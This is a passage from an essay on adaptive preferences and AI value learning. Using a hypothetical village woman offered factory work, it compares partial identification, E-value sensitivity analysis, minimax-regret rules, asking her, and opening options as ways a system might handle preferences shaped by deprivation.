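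The criticism applies to Goldin and Reck's idea of a fixed preference behind choices that vary with the frame, and with more force to adaptation. A woman who prefers to stay at home when there is no factory and to do paid work when there is one may have no third preference that explains both. The counterfactual preference is still meaningful, because what she would prefer after ten years with a factory is a fact about how she would respond, whether or not there is a rational agent inside her. The criticism counts against the further claim that she has really wanted this all along.

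A value learner could also attribute preferences to people without believing in an inner agent. A follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The follow-up proposes a different stance, in which we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences. If that is the purpose, accurate prediction cannot show that we attributed the right preferences, and we have to defend the choice on moral grounds.

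### Who decides that a preference is adapted?

People who call a preference adaptive are usually better off than the person who has it. Khader sees a danger in this, although she keeps the concept. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she rejects the view that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who accepts less than her share may be making the best bargain available, and may know exactly what she is giving up. Khader argues that outsiders who suspect a preference is adaptive should discuss it with the person who has it rather than decide for her.

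A value learner could easily do the opposite and treat every village woman who prefers home as adapted. It would then discount what 90 women told it. By the childhood figures, between 30 and 40 of those women would prefer home even if they had grown up with jobs. The discount would also fall mainly on poor women, since the system would be most likely to classify people with the fewest options as adapted.

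Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar objection about disability in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they are content to be disabled, and some say they would not choose otherwise. Other people often dismiss this as adaptation to a worse life. Barnes argues that the dismissal assumes disability makes a life worse, which is what it needs to prove. People could use similar reasoning to dismiss members of other minorities who say they are happy as they are.

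Her objection applies to the choice of restored options. An analyst studying people who use wheelchairs might define D = 1 as being able to walk, which treats the disability as the restriction, or as living in a city where every building has a ramp, which treats the stairs as the restriction. Estimates for the two conditions could differ widely, and by choosing one the analyst would take a side in the dispute before collecting any data.

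Armstrong and Mindermann hope that developers might draw normative assumptions from judgements that people share about one another. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of how ordinary people judge a woman who endures domestic violence, gives some idea of what these judgements are like. Respondents often thought that she had adapted, but they also tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and reflective of who she is. This supports Khader against theories on which such a woman must be irrational, but it is not evidence that her acceptance is good for her. Some respondents also tended to blame her for the abuse. Judgements varied with the respondent's gender and politics, so a developer who relied on them would have to choose whose judgements to use.

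### Taking preferences at face value

One response to these objections is to stop correcting preferences and serve the ones people have. This approach is common and can look neutral. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, including early work on training models from human comparisons, so it probably overrepresents researchers who use preference data. But developers also use preference data to tune chatbots.

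Taking preferences at face value requires assumptions about the planner too. An economist who reads preferences directly from choices assumes that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann say this approximation is often acceptable, but note that failing to achieve something does not show that a person wanted to fail. Stanford's slides also warn against treating behaviour as a true preference without modelling the circumstances behind it. A developer who relies on what people say assumes that their statements express what they value.

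For the village woman, the face-value approach means choosing Y(0) as the standard. The developer has decided that only her present preference matters, so the system will help her run her household and have no reason to mention a job, even if it could predict with certainty that she would want one after a few years beside a factory.

There are good reasons for a system to follow a person's stated wishes. She knows her own life better than a developer does, and if the system is allowed to override her wishes, whoever controls it can use that power for other ends. These reasons concern who should have authority over her life, so a developer who accepts them is also making a normative assumption.

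## What should a system conclude and do when the data leave several answers open?

In the job lottery, 1,000 women received an offer of factory work. A year later, 40% of them held a job, and 38% of the whole group wanted to work for pay throughout their lives. Suppose a developer decides to go by what these women would want if they all held the job. The complier estimate does not give that figure, because 60% of the women are never-takers who turned the job down, and nobody has observed how holding it would affect their wishes.

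### Reporting a range

Suppose 70% of the offered women who hold the job want lifelong work. They are 0.7 × 40% = 28% of all the women offered the job. The never-takers are the other 60%, and any number of them might want lifelong work if they held the job. So if everyone held the job, between 28% and 88% of the women would want lifelong work.

This is partial identification, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) defines it as a situation in which assumptions and observation rule out some possible answers but leave more than one. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used worst-case ranges for missing survey answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often so wide. Even with a million women in the lottery, the range would be 60 points wide.

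Assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. Of the women offered jobs, 38% want lifelong work. Women with jobs account for 28 of those percentage points, so never-takers account for the other 10.

| Assumption about the never-takers | Share who would want lifelong work if all held the job |
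|---|---|
| None | 28% to 88% |
| The job would put none of them off lifelong work | 38% to 88% |
| In addition, it would change them no more than it changed compliers | 38% to 50% |
| It would change them exactly as much as compliers | 38% + 0.60 × 20 = 50% |
| It would not change them at all | 38% |

The assumption in the third row accounts for most of the narrowing and is the hardest to defend. In the lottery that added childcare, more reluctant women accepted, and they appeared to change by 40 points, twice as much as the original compliers. The assumption in the second row is weaker and helps a little even where nobody has the option. In the village without jobs, it narrows the range from 0–100% to 10–100%.

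That is still nearly useless as a forecast. But if a system reported only 38% or only 50%, its user couldn't tell that the number came from the last or the second-last row of the table.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the lottery, the share of women who would want lifelong work is 38% plus 0.60 times the average effect on never-takers. That share is more than half only if the effect is above 20 percentage points, and readers can judge whether an effect that large is likely.

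Without a lottery, the usual worry is a hidden confounder. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues dealt with this in 1959. Critics had suggested that some unmeasured factor might explain why smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain the whole difference, such a factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one.

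A later measure, the E-value, gives the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ninefold risk, the E-value is 17.5. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a researcher can apply the E-value to a gap between two percentages by dividing one by the other. In the region with one job town, 66.7% of women in the town preferred paid work, compared with 18.2% of women elsewhere. The ratio is 3.67, so the E-value is 6.8.

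Access to jobs had no effect at all in that example, despite the reassuring E-value. A confounder whose link with the exposure is weaker than the E-value can still explain the whole association if its link with the outcome is strong enough. The link with the exposure can be as weak as Cornfield's minimum, which here is 3.67. Career-inclined women were 3.67 times as common in the town as elsewhere, and their inclination completely determined what they preferred. Such a confounder is rare in cancer research but an obvious possibility in preference research, where the hidden trait may be almost the same thing as the outcome.

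Researchers can also compare a hidden confounder with recorded ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel company Booking.com, calls this benchmarking. They might report, for example, that a hidden trait would need twice the influence of schooling to explain a result. This is easier to judge than an E-value, but schooling would be a poor comparison for the women's inclination.

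Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, objects that a threshold does not measure how plausible such a confounder is. He starts from a probability distribution in which strong confounding is unlikely and calculates the chance that the confounding exceeds the E-value. For 11 published associations, this chance ranged from about 0.4% to 58%. These figures probably understate the chance that confounding explains the whole association. In his model, the true ratio is the observed ratio divided by the bias, so a bias equal to the observed ratio would remove the effect, and the E-value is always larger than that. Costa acknowledges that the data cannot separate bias from effect, so the answer depends on the distribution he starts with.

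None of these methods can settle a disagreement about values. Suppose one developer wants the system to serve what never-takers want now, and another wants it to serve what they would want after holding the job. They could agree on every number in the table and on the strength of every confounder, and still disagree about which preferences to serve. The strength of the evidence for the 50% does not determine whether present preferences are the right standard. The developers could run the system under both standards to see whether its recommendations differ. Where they do, someone has to defend the choice of standard, as well as the choice of which options count as restored.

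### Acting on present preferences

A system that follows what the woman wants now does not need to estimate anything about never-takers. This approach also has a long tradition. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, recall that for about two centuries most economists accepted John Stuart Mill's view that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

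However, present preferences may have no special claim either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive surroundings. Unlike preferences that change through learning, these adapted preferences are no better informed or more rational than the ones they replaced. A system could try to combine a person's past, present and future preferences, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

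They propose aligning a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would presumably tell the village woman about a vacancy and not nag her about it. People disagree about how much further it should go, and the proposal leaves that dispute to the negotiation. Negotiation may be the right way to settle it, if women like her take part.

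*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, goes further and argues that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences at all. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would have AI adapt to people's values only once that minimum is met. Such a minimum would stop an assistant from lying about the factory's wages. But choosing between paid work and home is surely one of the legitimate trade-offs the paper leaves open.

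A system could instead look for actions that are safe under every preference the woman could have. Carroll and colleagues define such a criterion, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under all of her possible reward functions. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes, and in practice the criterion would often lead to inaction. For example, a factory that raises rents would fail because it is slightly worse for a woman who prefers home.

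### Acting on an estimate of what she would want

A system could instead follow the estimated counterfactual preference. This takes seriously the possibility that deprivation has taken a wish from the woman as well as a job. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions already shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance or health services discourage smoking.

But the estimate depends on judgements that she did not make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that attempts to correct or "launder" preferences always bring in outside value judgements, such as what counts as full information. Even a planner with accurate estimates may not know enough to overrule people. Manski and Sheshinski consider a planner who can require treatment A for everyone, require treatment B for everyone, or let people choose. In the village, suppose a job would work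 out well for 60% of women and staying at home for 50%, with 10% doing well either way. Under free choice, the share doing well could be anywhere from 10%, if every woman chose badly, to 100%, if every woman chose well. The planner could therefore know exactly what each requirement would achieve without knowing whether either beats free choice.

Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should stop claiming to know the best paternalistic policy, and should treat the planner as having limited rationality too. Their analysis assumes that people have stable underlying preferences and merely make mistakes in pursuing them. The planner's task is harder if those preferences depend on the options.

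Statistical predictions have generally outperformed expert judgement since psychologists began comparing them in the mid-twentieth century, even when the experts had additional information. A defender of the estimate could argue that a system might likewise predict better than the woman how a job would suit her. Manski and Sheshinski, who discuss this evidence in connection with doctors and clinical guidelines, reply that the studies compared forecasts of illness, whereas the right treatment also depends on what the patient values. The same objection applies in the village, where what the woman values is in dispute.

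Another problem is who may overrule her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for her long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. It leaves both questions open. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that a system's built-in standards can in principle coerce its users, and that whoever set those standards is then the main coercer. Whether they do so depends on background conditions. The charge of coercion would be plausible if the assistant were the village woman's only way of applying for a family allowance and it kept steering her towards the factory, but much weaker if she could use another app.

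### Minimising the largest regret

A system that cannot tell which value in the range is right can still compare the regret each action risks, meaning how far the action could fall short of the best alternative. Manski explains that no rule for choosing under such uncertainty is clearly best, but that one reasonable rule is to pick the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

He illustrates this with young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of those did not reoffend within two years. Of the 89% who were not confined, 41% did not reoffend. Confining nobody looks better at face value, but judges may have confined the boys who were most likely to reoffend. Without assumptions about how each boy would have behaved under the other sentence, the figures are consistent with a wide range of effects of confinement.

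| Policy | Share who would not reoffend | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 2.5% to 91.5% | 47.5 − 2.5 = 45 points |
| Confine nobody | 36.5% to 47.5% | 91.5 − 36.5 = 55 points |

The rule therefore favours confining every young offender, because judges used confinement so rarely that the data leave open the possibility that it would have worked extremely well. That is an uncomfortable reason to lock them all up, and the calculation leaves out the harm that confinement does to the boys.

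For the same reason, the rule could favour pushing women into careers. Suppose a ministry will either fund career training for all 1,000 women who got the job offer, fund a family allowance for all of them, or let each woman choose between the two. A plan suits a woman if it matches what she would want after holding the job. Suppose also that women who choose for themselves follow their present wishes.

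| Plan | When it does worst | Women it then suits | Best alternative | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for all | The job would change no never-taker's wishes | 38% | Choice, 100% | 62 points |
| Allowance for all | Every never-taker would want lifelong work | 12% | Training, 88% | 76 points |
| Each woman chooses | Every never-taker would want lifelong work | 50% | Training, 88% | 38 points |

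Letting the women choose has the smallest worst-case regret, even though the calculation scores it by preferences that many of them do not have yet. Training for all would suit more women only if holding the job would lead more than 31% of the women, or just over half of the never-takers, to want lifelong work. Among compliers, the net change was 20%.

This is a fairly strong argument for choice in the example, but it depends on the list of plans. If the ministry had considered only the two uniform plans, the largest regrets would have been 44 points for training and 76 for the allowance, and the rule would have selected training for everyone. The argument also counts every mismatch as equally bad and assumes that no husband or mother-in-law makes the choice. The rule still depends on the normative assumption, because if plans were judged by present wishes, free choice would suit everybody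 and there would be no uncertainty to manage.

### Asking her

The system could describe its uncertainty to the woman and ask what she wants it to do. It might tell her that some women like her came to want lifelong work after taking a job, that nobody knows how those who refused one would have felt, and that she can choose whether to hear about vacancies. This respects her authority and may reveal a hidden constraint. It also gives her a chance to correct false beliefs before she answers. Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting these changed the preferences.

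However, Edelman and colleagues point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so choosing which ones to ask about already requires a theory of what people value. An assistant that asks the woman to weigh wages against time with her children may never learn that she cares most about her neighbours' respect. She may also decline to hear about vacancies for the same reason she does not want a job, in which case her consent to being left alone is itself adapted.

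Asking her again later would not fully solve this. Kanwal and Tran suggest a test of reflective endorsement, which checks whether a person, looking back, supports the way things went. Suppose the woman stays at home, is content, and says at sixty that she is glad the assistant never pressed her to take a job. If it had pressed her and she had taken one, she might have said at sixty that she was glad it did, so either life could pass the test.

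### Helping to open the option

Where no employer hires women, the system could help to change that by telling the ministry how many women would use a bus, finding out who offers childcare, or helping a group of women to apply together. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that the less certain a system is about a person's preferences, the more it should preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future. According to Manski and Sheshinski, traditional economics also supports expanding people's options, because a rational person loses nothing when a planner adds an option at no cost.

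The advantage is that nobody has to know where in the range the truth lies. A settled woman can decline, a constrained woman can accept, and a woman whose preferences have adapted can find out over time what she wants.

But opening an option is not neutral. Kanwal and Tran write that any designed system makes some actions easier and others harder. The ministry's bus uses money that could have paid for a clinic. If rents rise, staying at home may become harder. Relatives may blame a woman for refusing a job that was previously out of her reach. Choosing which option to open is also a judgement about what women ought to be able to do, although it imposes less on them than deciding what they ought to want.

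An open offer may also fail to reach the never-takers, as the job lottery did. If the system treats a refusal as proof that a woman's preference is settled, it has a reason to stop considering her case. The offer would have to stay open for years, without pressure, and on terms that women with children could accept. A short trial that a woman can leave without penalty would also help, because she could learn about the work without giving up her life at home.

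Opening the option and leaving the choice to her seems the best of these courses when the burden on other people is small and she can still afford to stay at home. Otherwise, the village would have to decide whether the tradeoff is worth making, because the system should not decide that alone.

### Waiting for better evidence

A developer has good reason to wait for a narrower range only if waiting would bring a new kind of evidence, such as answers from women who have gained the option, or if the action is hard to undo. Persuading a woman to sell the family's field is hard to undo, unlike telling her about a vacancy. Waiting harms people who may already have gone without the option for decades. If a forty-year-old woman has 20 working years left, a three-year trial of the bus uses up 15% of them, and an estimate of the effect of ten years' access would arrive when half of them were gone.

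Experiments could bring such evidence sooner. Manski shows that a planner can often reduce the largest regret by dividing people between two treatments. If the only other options were to give all the women training or all of them the allowance, giving training to a random 63% and the allowance to the rest would cut the largest regret from 44 points to 28 and also produce data. He adds that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid dividing people this way. A lottery is easier to justify when there are too few places for everyone, as in Tonga, than when a developer withholds something from half its users to study the effect.

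The women should also be able to refuse to take part. The experiment may change what they want, and a consent form that mentions only interviews would leave out this main effect. A factory or a bus also affects neighbours who did not consent, so a trial that assigns whole villages needs some form of agreement from each village as well as from individuals.

Requiring consent leaves some women out of the estimate. If women must agree to take a job to join the study, most volunteers will already want one, just as the applicants in Tonga already wanted to emigrate. A researcher could instead ask only for permission to send offers that the woman may ignore and to interview her from time to time. Some settled and adapted women might agree to that. Others would refuse and remain outside the data, so to report the result honestly, the researcher would have to widen the range.
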